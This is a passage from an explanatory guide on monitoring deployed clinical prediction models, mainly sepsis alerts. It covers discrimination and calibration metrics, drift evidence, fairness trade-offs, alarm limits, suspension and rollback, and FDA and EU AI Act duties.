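Here *S*₁ is the score of the patient with sepsis and *S*₀ the score of the patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 80 and 40, and three without it score 60, 30 and 10. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but nurses work with one threshold and need to know about the errors the model makes at that threshold. Let TP be the number of flagged patients with sepsis, FP the number of flagged patients without it, FN the number of missed cases and TN the number of remaining patients.

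| Metric | Formula | Invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP/(TP + FN) | 400/500 = 80% |
| Specificity | TN/(TN + FP) | 9,100/9,500 = 95.8% |
| False-alarm rate | FP/(TN + FP) | 400/9,500 = 4.2% |
| Precision | TP/(TP + FP) | 400/800 = 50% |
| Sepsis among unflagged patients | FN/(FN + TN) | 100/9,200 = 1.1% |
| Alert rate | (TP + FP)/all patients | 800/10,000 = 8% |

A model with a higher AUROC can still have lower precision. In the 2026 test of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. With thresholds that caught 60% of cases at each site, precision was 20% at MetroHealth and 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was much rarer among the MetroHealth patients, so a larger share of the alerts there were false.

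Precision can change with the seasons for the same reason. If sepsis cases in the invented hospital fell from 500 to 250 a month, and sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would drop from 50% to about 33% even though the model had not gotten worse. Reports of precision should therefore include the sepsis rate.

The time allowed between an alert and the illness also changes the figures. Wong and colleagues found that when they counted every prediction separately and required sepsis to follow within four hours, sensitivity fell from 60% to between 25% and 44%. With that four-hour limit, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each true one. The hospital should set the time limit and its definition of sepsis before launch.

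### Calibration

Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. It applies only if the provider states what probability each score represents, since a score of 40 out of 100 needn't mean a 40% chance.

The simplest measure is the observed/expected ratio, the number of cases divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. Suppose the invented hospital's predictions for a month add up to 500 cases, but 650 patients have sepsis. The ratio is 650/500, or 1.3. If the model still ranks the patients in the same way, AUROC doesn't change, but decisions based on the probabilities may. If a missed case is as bad as 20 unnecessary work-ups, patients with a risk above about 4.8% need a work-up. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% would fall below that threshold, even though the real risk is about 5.2%.

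*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports a test of a model for Dutch general practice on 440 patients from a teaching hospital. The C-statistic was a respectable 0.84, but about 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the model predicted.

A ratio close to 1 can hide errors that cancel out, with predictions too low for some patients and too high for others. The calibration slope and intercept help to find them. An analyst fits this equation to past cases, where *p* is the predicted probability:

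ln(P(*Y* = 1)/P(*Y* = 0)) = α + β ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The ideal slope, β, is 1 and the ideal intercept, α, is 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a real risk of about 83%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of about 17%. Analysts often fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept separately. A negative intercept then means that the predictions are too high overall. Analysts have to use the same method every month. A plot of predicted against observed risk can also show an error confined to one range of scores, which a straight line can miss.

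### A provider's figures and a hospital's own

Epic's first sepsis model gives hospitals a good reason to measure all this themselves. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), tested version 1 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

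The errors at the alert threshold were more worrying. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. An alert could have been most useful for patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 of them, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Later research also found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

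The 0.63 is now mainly of historical interest. At the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. Version 2 was better at every site, but every site had tuned it on local data before launch, so the results don't show how an untuned copy would perform. The study also used data from immediately after launch, so it can't show how long the improvement lasts.

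### Four systems over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on how these metrics change over time. It followed four AI systems in routine use at a large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time. The table gives the results at validation, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

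| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, based on scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In System A's first six months, AUROC fell by 0.01, which could be due to chance, but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, which almost certainly was not. System B followed the same pattern. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would probably have concluded that both systems were fine.

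Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates before discrimination. System D does not fit that conclusion well. Its AUROC, which measures discrimination, fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. A deployer should therefore track both calibration and discrimination.

Missing inputs and delays were early signs of declining performance. In Systems A and B, the inputs increasingly missing were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. Calibration tended to be worse in periods with more missing inputs and longer delays. For System A, the standardised coefficients were −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for delay, but only −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time, measures of missing data and delay explained an additional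 21% to 28% of the variation in performance, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of the patient population.

These signs appeared before or alongside the decline in calibration. They were visible immediately, whereas outcomes were known only after 1 to 3 days for System A, 3 to 14 days for System B and 2 to 8 weeks for System C.

The study has one author and covers one organisation. The systems are anonymous, so nobody can compare the results with other tests of the same products. The study also shows only associations. Each system has only 18 to 24 months of data, and two things that both get steadily worse will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis adjusts for time, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

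The decline may have other explanations. The average slope had already fallen by 0.08 in the first three months, so part of the change may come from differences between tidy validation data and live data rather than gradual deterioration. Systems A and B also prompt staff to act. If staff treat high-risk patients successfully, fewer of those patients have the predicted event, which lowers the slope. Kopanitsa acknowledges this effect but does not model it. The share of System A patients with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which makes a large effect less likely.

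The size of the prediction errors is unclear as well. System A's intercept reached −0.36, but the paper doesn't state whether Kopanitsa estimated it together with the slope or with the slope fixed at 1. The two methods would imply opposite errors for a typical patient. Still, checking for missing and late inputs takes so little effort that the study is reason enough to do it.

### Outcomes that arrive late

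Late outcomes can make a model appear less accurate than it is. Suppose that by the end of the month, the invented hospital has confirmed sepsis in only 300 of the 400 flagged patients who have it. Precision would appear to be 37.5% instead of 50%. Giving every case the same time to develop, say 14 days, and grouping the results by prediction date corrects this.

If the outcome takes months, the deployer can use a proxy, an earlier event that usually goes with it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could track how well the model predicts 5-day survival. A bank might count missed payments in the first three months of a loan instead of waiting two years for defaults. The deployer should first use past cases to check that the proxy would have revealed earlier problems. It should keep checking, because the proxy can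 stop predicting the outcome. For example, if the bank starts offering new customers a three-month payment holiday, nobody will miss a payment in that period.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, so even its model's AUROC is hard to interpret. If the bank raises its standards, the borrowers it accepts will be more alike, and the model will usually seem to rank them less well even though it hasn't changed.

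Credit records can show how some refused applicants managed loans from other lenders, but those applicants may differ from the ones every lender refused. The bank can also compare similar applicants who happened to meet strict or lenient loan officers, much as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges.

The most reliable method is to approve a small random sample of applicants who would normally just miss the threshold. The bank can then estimate from their repayments how many similar people it has wrongly refused. A loan that someone cannot repay harms that person as well as the bank, so the loans should be small, and the sample should exclude anyone whose application suggests they can't afford one. The bank will therefore learn little about applicants far below the threshold.

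In the invented hospital, patients with unrecognised sepsis are the equivalent of the refused applicants. To estimate how many there are, clinicians can review random samples of unflagged patients' records, taking more from groups where cases are common, and then weight the results:

estimated missed cases = Σ (patients in the group ÷ records reviewed) × cases found

Suppose the hospital reviews 140 of the 700 patients just below the threshold and finds 10 cases, then reviews 170 of the other 8,500 and finds one. The estimate is 5 × 10 + 50 × 1, or 100 missed cases, and estimated sensitivity is 400/500, or 80%. But the single case from the larger group accounts for half of the estimated missed cases. If the reviewers had found none in that group, estimated sensitivity would be 89%, and if they had found two, 73%. One month's review is too small to rely on, so the hospital should combine several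 months.

### Outcomes that the model changes

When people act on a model's output, they can change the records used to evaluate it, making the model look better or worse than it is. For example, an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Many definitions of sepsis include these orders, so a doubtful case may then count as confirmed, making the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change significantly after version 2 launched.

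Successful treatment makes the model look worse. Suppose 400 of the 800 flagged patients would have developed sepsis, but early treatment prevents it in 100 of them. Measured precision falls from 50% to 37.5%, and measured sensitivity from 80% to 75%. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, when a model raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, measured precision had a relative error of about 65%, although the model had not changed.

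Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back:

corrected precision = P(*D* | *A*) − *CE*/P(*A*)

*D* is the outcome, *A* is an alert, and *CE* is the model's effect on the overall rate of the outcome, which is negative if the model prevents cases. In the example, the model prevents 100 cases among 10,000 patients, so *CE* is −0.01, and P(*A*) is 0.08. Corrected precision is 0.375 + 0.01/0.08, or 50%.

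The arithmetic is easy, but *CE* is hard to estimate. The hospital has to know how much more treatment patients receive because of the model and how well that treatment works, after adjusting for every important difference between treated and untreated patients. Nobody can fully test whether the hospital has adjusted for all of them. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, while Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. The evidence for the method comes only from simulations.

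A holdout avoids most of these assumptions. The hospital calculates scores for everyone but hides them for a random group of patients, then measures the model on that group. But hiding the scores of 5% of patients in the invented hospital would leave about 20 people with sepsis each month without an alert they would otherwise have had. Excluding the patients with the highest scores from the holdout would protect those most at risk, but the hospital would then learn nothing about the model's most important alerts.

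Holdouts are easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the scores help, as in the Colorado child-protection trial. Once staff depend on an alert, any holdout should be short, have a rule for stopping early, and require an ethics committee's approval. Running a new version silently beside the current one is usually better, because no patient loses an alert. All four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues kept version 1 running in the background after version 2 took over.

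Outcomes for all patients are a poor measure of the model. Ansari and colleagues point out that deaths may not fall even if the model works, because clinicians may distrust the alerts or lack an effective treatment. A drop in deaths may also be due to the season or some other change in care.

### Groups of people

An average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. The hospital should calculate sensitivity, precision and calibration by age, sex, ethnicity and language, although small groups need more months of data. It should also compare how often inputs are missing in each group, since patients with sparse records may get less reliable scores. These checks are easy to neglect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers and found that they focus much more on performance and drift than on the responsible use of models.

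AUROC by group is not enough, because a model can rank patients equally well within two groups and still give one group lower scores, so that more of that group's cases go without an alert. The fairness audit by Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from different sepsis rates, but it reported each group's sepsis rates, scores and AUROC, not the share of cases missed at the alert threshold.

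Some fairness goals also conflict with each other. Suppose 4,000 of the invented hospital's patients are older, of whom 400 have sepsis, and 6,000 are younger, of whom 100 have it. The model catches 80% of cases in both groups, and half of all alerts are correct in both. An alert therefore means the same thing for everyone. But the false-alarm rates differ greatly:

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
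| Patients with sepsis | 400 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 320 | 80 |
| False alarms | 320 | 80 |
| Patients without sepsis | 3,600 | 5,900 |
| False-alarm rate | 8.9% | 1.4% |

This follows from the definitions. If *r* is the share of a group with the outcome, then

false-alarm rate = *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

When the base rate *r* differs between groups, a model with the same precision and sensitivity for each group must have different false-alarm rates, unless it raises no false alarms or catches no cases. The hospital could set the false-alarm rate to 4.2% for both groups and keep sensitivity at 80%, but then about 68% of alerts would be correct for older patients and only 24% for younger patients.

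The same conflict affects the probabilities themselves. If they are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's outcome rate, *r*. Let *m*₁ be the average prediction for people who have the outcome and *m*₀ the average for those who don't. Then *r* = *r* *m*₁ + (1 − *r*)*m*₀. Unless the predictions are perfect, this equation has only one solution for *r*, so two groups with different rates of sepsis cannot both have calibrated predictions and the same *m*₁ and *m*₀. Retraining cannot remove this conflict while the rates differ and the model makes mistakes.

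The decision owner therefore has to choose which differences matter most. For a sepsis alert, missed cases do the most harm, so sensitivity should come first. Calibration should come second, so that a given predicted risk means the same for everyone. For a model that selects benefit claimants for fraud investigations, the false-alarm rate deserves more weight, because an investigation can harm an innocent person. The outcome data may also be biased. If doctors recognise sepsis less often in patients who don't speak the local language, many of the cases the model misses in that group will never be recorded, and its measured sensitivity for the group will be too high.

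### Results for the people affected

Even an accurate model can leave people worse off. The hospital should measure the time from an alert to an examination and to antibiotics, and how many flagged patients received antibiotics they did not need. It should also check how long unflagged patients wait, because nurses who answer alerts have less time for everyone else. It should report these figures alongside measures of how well people review the model's output.

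Complaints and appeals can reveal faults that no one thought to measure, but their number is a poor estimate of how common those faults are. Suppose a benefits agency cuts 10,000 payments, 200 people appeal and 120 win. Then 60% of appeals succeed, and successful appeals make up 1.2% of all cuts. The true share of wrong decisions could be far from either figure, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal and many people may not know they can appeal. The agency should track both figures, sort successful appeals by cause, and review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. In hospitals, patients often don't know a model was involved, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the model is working well.

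The invented hospital could start with the metrics in this table. The times assume that it confirms most sepsis diagnoses within 14 days.

| Metric | Data needed | Earliest availability | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rate and delay, by field | Input log with times | Same day | Head of clinical informatics |
| Alert rate and score distribution | All scores, including those below the threshold | Same day for alerts; weekly for the distribution | Head of clinical informatics |
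| Time from alert to examination | Alert log and nursing records | Same day | Clinical director |
| Precision, with the sepsis rate | Alerts and final diagnoses | 14 days after the prediction | Clinical director |
| AUROC and calibration | Scores, predicted probabilities and final diagnoses | 14 days after the end of the month | Head of clinical informatics |
| Sensitivity | Final diagnoses and a random review of unflagged patients | About a month for a first estimate; several months for a reliable one | Clinical director |
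| Sensitivity, precision and calibration by group | The same data, with age, sex, ethnicity and language | Several months, longer for small groups | Clinical director |
| Complaints and requests for a second examination | Patient relations and ward records | Days to months | Clinical director |

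## What should happen when a measurement crosses its limit?

An alarm limit is a preset value of a metric that requires a specified response when crossed. The hospital should set its limits before launch, because people who have invested in a running model will be tempted to explain away each bad month.

The limit depends on how much harm the decision owner will accept and on how much the metric varies by chance. The invented hospital has 500 sepsis cases a month, and its model catches 80% of them. Even if nothing changes, that share will vary from month to month, with a standard error of

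√(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. A common convention sets limits three standard errors either side of the expected value, here at roughly 75% and 85%. These are called three-sigma limits, and a sound model crosses them in about one month in 370. The upper limit matters too, since a jump to 90% may mean that doctors have started recording sepsis differently.

Suppose the clinical director will not accept a sensitivity below 75% (more than 125 missed cases a month). The lower three-sigma limit is almost the same, so it is a poor safeguard. If true sensitivity fell to exactly 75%, it would raise an alarm in only about 44% of months. A limit two standard errors below 80%, at about 76.4%, would catch the same fall in 78% of months, but it would also raise a false alarm about once every 40 months. If the director would not accept anything below 78%, a single month's figure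 would not be enough to tell whether sensitivity had fallen that far, and the hospital would have to combine several months.

The standard error of 1.8 points also depends on the hospital finding every case the model missed. If the hospital estimates the number of missed cases from a monthly review of 310 unflagged patients' records, as described earlier, the standard error is nearer 8 points. Even with perfect records, a small hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month would have wide three-sigma limits, at 63% and 97%. Changes in the mix of patients add variation, so a hospital should check any calculated limits against several months of real data.

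### False alarms and slow ones

If a hospital tests 20 independent metrics a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

So staff would have something to investigate in 64% of months even if the model were working perfectly. Real metrics often move together, which changes the figure, but false alarms would still be a problem. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work on such systems. Respondents reported that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring caused alert fatigue.

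One remedy is to have fewer alarms. In *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease*, Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026) suggest that health systems define at least two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review, such as a sustained decline in calibration or worsening results for one group of patients. A hospital can still record other metrics and use them to find the cause of an alarm.

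Another remedy is a control chart, which plots a metric over time along with its limits, usually set at three sigma. With 20 independent metrics, three-sigma limits reduce the share of months with a false alarm from 64% to about 5%. But each month's alarm depends only on that month's value, so the chart is slow to detect small changes. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 78%, the model would miss ten more patients a month, and the chart would take about 27 months on average to raise an alarm.

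A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such changes sooner by adding up small deviations. The hospital expects 100 missed cases a month and wants to detect an increase of ten, so it allows for half of that increase and counts only misses above 105:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + missed cases − 105)

If the number of sepsis cases varies from month to month, the hospital can instead subtract 21% of each month's cases. Setting the alarm to go off when *S* passes 40 makes false alarms about as rare as they are with the control chart's lower limit. The table shows hypothetical monthly figures after a drop to about 78%.

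| Month | Missed cases | Missed cases − 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 106 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 115 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 103 | −2 | 16 |
| 5 | 114 | 9 | 25 |
| 6 | 109 | 4 | 29 |
| 7 | 117 | 12 | 41 |

No month comes near the control chart's limit of about 127 missed cases, but the running total (CUSUM) crosses its limit of 40 in month 7. On average, a CUSUM would take eight or nine months to detect this slip, and the model would miss about 85 extra patients in that time. Lowering the CUSUM's limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. A sudden drop in sensitivity to 68% would almost certainly trigger both methods in the first month.

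Some faults need no statistics. If blood results stop reaching the model, someone should act that day.

### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

The jump in Epic's sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, described earlier, shows how an alarm might have worked in practice. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The study's weekly figures can be used to estimate when an alarm would have gone off.

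In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, between 8.5% and 9.6% of patients set off an alert each day. An upper three-sigma limit based on those weeks would be about 10%. The share was still 9% in the week of the first case, but rose to 10.6% the next week and 15% the week after. The number of alerts at first fell from 921 a day to 911, because the hospitals were emptying. The number would have crossed its own limit a week or two after the share did, depending on how the analyst estimated ordinary variation.

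The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. A chart of the share of patients with alerts might therefore have given about two weeks' warning, although a single hospital's figures vary more than these pooled ones. No preset limit appears in the published accounts. The pause followed complaints from nurses, who found the volume of alerts untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

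It is unclear whether the extra alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls them spurious, but Wong and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who were very ill.

Pausing the alerts could have been right even if they were accurate, because nurses have time to answer only a limited number and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. A deployer therefore needs to set a limit on workload as well as on accuracy. If the hypothetical hospital can spare 150 nursing hours a month and each examination takes ten minutes, its limit is 900 alerts a month, even if all are correct.

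### Choosing a response

When an alarm goes off, the hospital should investigate and let the cause determine what it does next. It should start with the quickest checks, which are whether the inputs are arriving and still mean the same thing, whether the patients have changed, and whether doctors are recording sepsis differently. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* matches causes with remedies. After an update to the record system, the hospital may need to correct how the model reads a variable. If a disease becomes more or less common, recalibration may be enough, whereas a new treatment may require retraining.

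Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks patients. It suits a model that ranks patients well but predicts 500 cases when 650 occur. It cannot repair a model that has become worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. Such a model needs retraining on newer data, which in effect produces a new model.

Gourishankar and Shalhout propose giving these decisions to a standing group of clinical leaders, technical experts, quality specialists and people responsible for equity. This group suits retraining, which takes weeks, but an urgent fault needs one person who can act at once. Their article is a commentary and does not test this proposal. The times in the table below are also suggestions for the invented hospital, not research findings.

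| Response | When to use it | Who may order it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any alarm | Head of clinical informatics | Start the same day; report within two working days |
| Add review | Sensitivity has probably fallen, cause unknown | Clinical director | Within 24 hours |
| Restrict use | The fault affects one ward or group of patients | Clinical director or senior doctor on duty | Same day |
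| Recalibrate or retrain | Patients or data have changed lastingly | Clinical director, once the validator has tested the result | Weeks |
| Suspend | Inputs are wrong, alerts exceed the nurses' capacity, or the model does worse than the fallback process | Clinical director, head of clinical informatics or senior doctor on duty | Within an hour |
| Retire | Repairs keep failing, or the fallback process works as well | Clinical director, after consulting the chief medical officer | On a planned date |

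Staff should not have to try these responses in order. If the system starts attaching one patient's blood results to another, for example, the senior doctor should suspend the alert immediately. Extra review also takes staff time. Examining the patients who score just below the threshold, for instance, takes 117 nursing hours a month.

### Should stopping be easier than restarting?

A senior doctor on night duty should be able to suspend the alert, but only the clinical director should be able to restart it. Staff will notice a mistaken suspension at once and the director can reverse it the next day, whereas a mistaken decision to continue may harm patients for months before anyone notices. The people who chose the model also have reasons to keep it. In the Robodebt scheme, for example, departments continued to use income averaging for years after the first legal warning.

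A suspended model should normally return to use only after the cause is known, the repair has been tested and the validator agrees that the model is fit for use. During the suspension, the model can keep scoring patients without displaying the scores, which gives the validator data for that judgement.

The main objection is that stopping a useful model also harms people. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies that measured deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). If the alerts caused that whole difference, and 14% of the invented hospital's 500 sepsis patients died with the alert running, switching it off would lead to about 16 more deaths a month. That figure is probably too high, because other factors may explain part of the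 difference. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably. Even so, a hospital should not assume that suspending its alert would do no harm.

A model that has got worse may still be better than the fallback process. Suppose nurses working without the alert would recognise 65% of sepsis cases in time, and the model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 72%. Switching the model off would add 35 missed cases a month. The hospital should compare the model's current performance with the fallback process, because it can no longer choose the model's earlier performance.

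It also has to allow for false alarms. Let *q* be the chance that the model really is faulty, *a* the extra cases missed each day by stopping a sound model, and *b* the extra cases missed each day by keeping a faulty one. Suspension misses fewer cases if

*q* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If suspending a sound model would do as much harm as leaving a faulty one running, suspension is justified only when the model is more likely faulty than not. One poor monthly figure is seldom enough to conclude that, but evidence that the feed is mixing up patients is. If even a faulty model misses fewer cases than the fallback process, *b* is negative and suspension never reduces missed cases, though an unmanageable workload may still justify it.

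The objection is a good reason to require evidence before a suspension and to keep suspensions short, but a weaker reason to make a doctor find someone more senior at night. The clinical director should have to confirm or end any suspension by the next day, and be able to end it at once if the alarm was plainly false. The case for an easy stop is stronger where a model's errors mainly harm the people it selects, as in a search for benefit fraud, since a pause will often cost the agency money but spare innocent people an investigation.

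### Working without the model

A right to suspend a model is of little use if the work cannot continue without it. The hospital therefore has to write down, fund and practise a fallback process before launch.

Older sepsis warning systems used simple clinical rules, so the hospital could return to a checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing rate and similar signs. If the checklist takes two minutes and nurses complete it for all 10,000 patients, it will take about 333 hours a month, compared with about 133 for answering the model's alerts. The department must therefore find another 200 hours. If it can't, the hospital could check only patients with signs of infection, but it should first estimate how many cases that would miss.

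Everyone who relies on the alert also has to know that it is off, or they may take the absence of alerts as reassurance. Anyone who uses the scores for another purpose, such as planning beds, has to know too.

Staff skill is harder to replace than staff hours. Nurses who joined after launch may never have looked for sepsis without an alert, and experienced nurses may have lost the habit. The monthly exercise suggested earlier, in which a nurse examines randomly chosen patients before seeing any score, would give staff regular practice. Few of those patients would have sepsis, but staff can practice on more cases by training with old records. The best time to measure how well staff detect sepsis without alerts is before launch, when no alerts have to be turned off to do it.

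The hospital should rehearse the switch, including at least once at night. A rehearsal may reveal that the duty doctor lacks the right password or that nobody has printed the checklist.

### Changing the model

A new version can fix one fault and introduce another, so the hospital should test it on its own past patients before installing it. Running both versions on the same records makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that among one month's 500 sepsis cases, the new version catches 30 that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught. The gain is ten cases, but its standard error is about √(30 + 20), or seven, so chance could easily explain it. At the same rates, the gain over a year's 6,000 cases would be 120 with a standard error of about 24, which is much stronger evidence.

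After that test, the hospital can run the new version silently for a few weeks to check it on live data. It should also set a new threshold and new alarm limits, because the old ones were set for a different model. Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one fails. The model owner should keep the old version, its settings and its threshold ready to use, and check that it still works with the current data feed.

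Some changes happen without the hospital deciding to make them. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that a product built on another company's general-purpose model may behave differently when that company retrains the model. The contract's clause on advance notice of changes should therefore also cover the product's components.

The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices with AI software in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Its final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one. The plan includes a protocol for each change, covering data management, retraining,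 performance tests and the update procedure. It also includes an assessment of the benefits and risks, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*, which describes the December 2024 version of the guidance.

These plans give manufacturers a reason to decide how to test a change before they have a result to defend. But the FDA reviews the manufacturer's methods, not how the update will perform in a particular hospital, and the hospital may receive a new version without a new FDA decision to alert it. The hospital should ask for the plan, or at least the list of permitted changes, and run its own test.

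European law also favours changes planned in advance. Under the AI Act, a change can count as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital should get the provider's written confirmation before recalibrating a model itself.

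### Duties to suspend and report

Some alarms trigger legal duties for deployers of high-risk systems under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended in July 2026. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, broadly to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and must, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. These duties start on the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

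The article gives no figure for how far performance must fall. A deployer's own limits therefore matter legally as well as clinically, because a crossed limit could be evidence that the deployer had reason to see a risk. Whenever the hospital suspends its alert for safety reasons, someone should check the same day whether the hospital must also inform the authority.

The deployer has a further duty after a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. It must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties. The final deadline is normally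 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

One example in the draft is a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, causing a doctor to overlook a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. A missed sepsis case could fit that description, but the hypothetical model misses 100 cases a month even when it works as expected. The draft defines a malfunction partly as a failure to achieve the provider's stated performance, but it also lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, so it is unclear whether every harmful miss counts. For AI that is itself a medical device, the Act limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and medical-device law covers other incidents.

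The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The European Commission mentions software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as alterations to consider. The same restriction presumably applies to a deployer acting in place of a provider who can't be reached. Before anyone repairs the model or restores an older version, the hospital should save the logs, the inputs, the version number and the threshold.

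## How often should audits occur?

The people who run a model also calculate its metrics and respond to its alarms, so it is hard for them to notice if they are doing either badly. An audit can find these problems, but it takes money and staff time, so an organisation has to decide how long it can go between audits.

### What an audit examines

An auditor should check that the metrics are calculated correctly. If the invented hospital's monthly report gives a precision of 50%, the auditor recalculates it from the original alerts and diagnoses. The results may differ if, for example, the analyst leaves out patients who moved to another hospital before anyone diagnosed them. Monitoring probably wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it would affect every month's figure in much the same way.

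The auditor also checks whether the use of the model has spread. The clinical director approved the scores for prompting a nurse to examine a patient. The access log shows who actually opens them, and if a bed manager looks at them every morning, the auditor should ask why. Some models may not be on the organisation's books at all. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) therefore tells internal auditors to check that a bank's inventory of models is accurate and complete. (The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, adopted the text from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011.)

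The auditor can read a sample of overrides. Suppose the hospital lets clinicians dismiss an alert only if they record a specific explanation. If 60 randomly chosen dismissals all have one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all dismissals lack one. Alarms are rarer, so the auditor can check who investigated each one, what they found and what changed.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the decision owner acted. If the clinical director received a report about falling sensitivity, there should be a recorded decision in response, and the live system should match that decision. An auditor who had asked Robodebt's managers for the final 2018 legal advice would have discovered that nobody had finalised it.

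Staff who use a model can't be relied on to raise these problems. The FDIC warns that they are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, and that they focus on whatever affects their measured performance.

### Who should carry it out?

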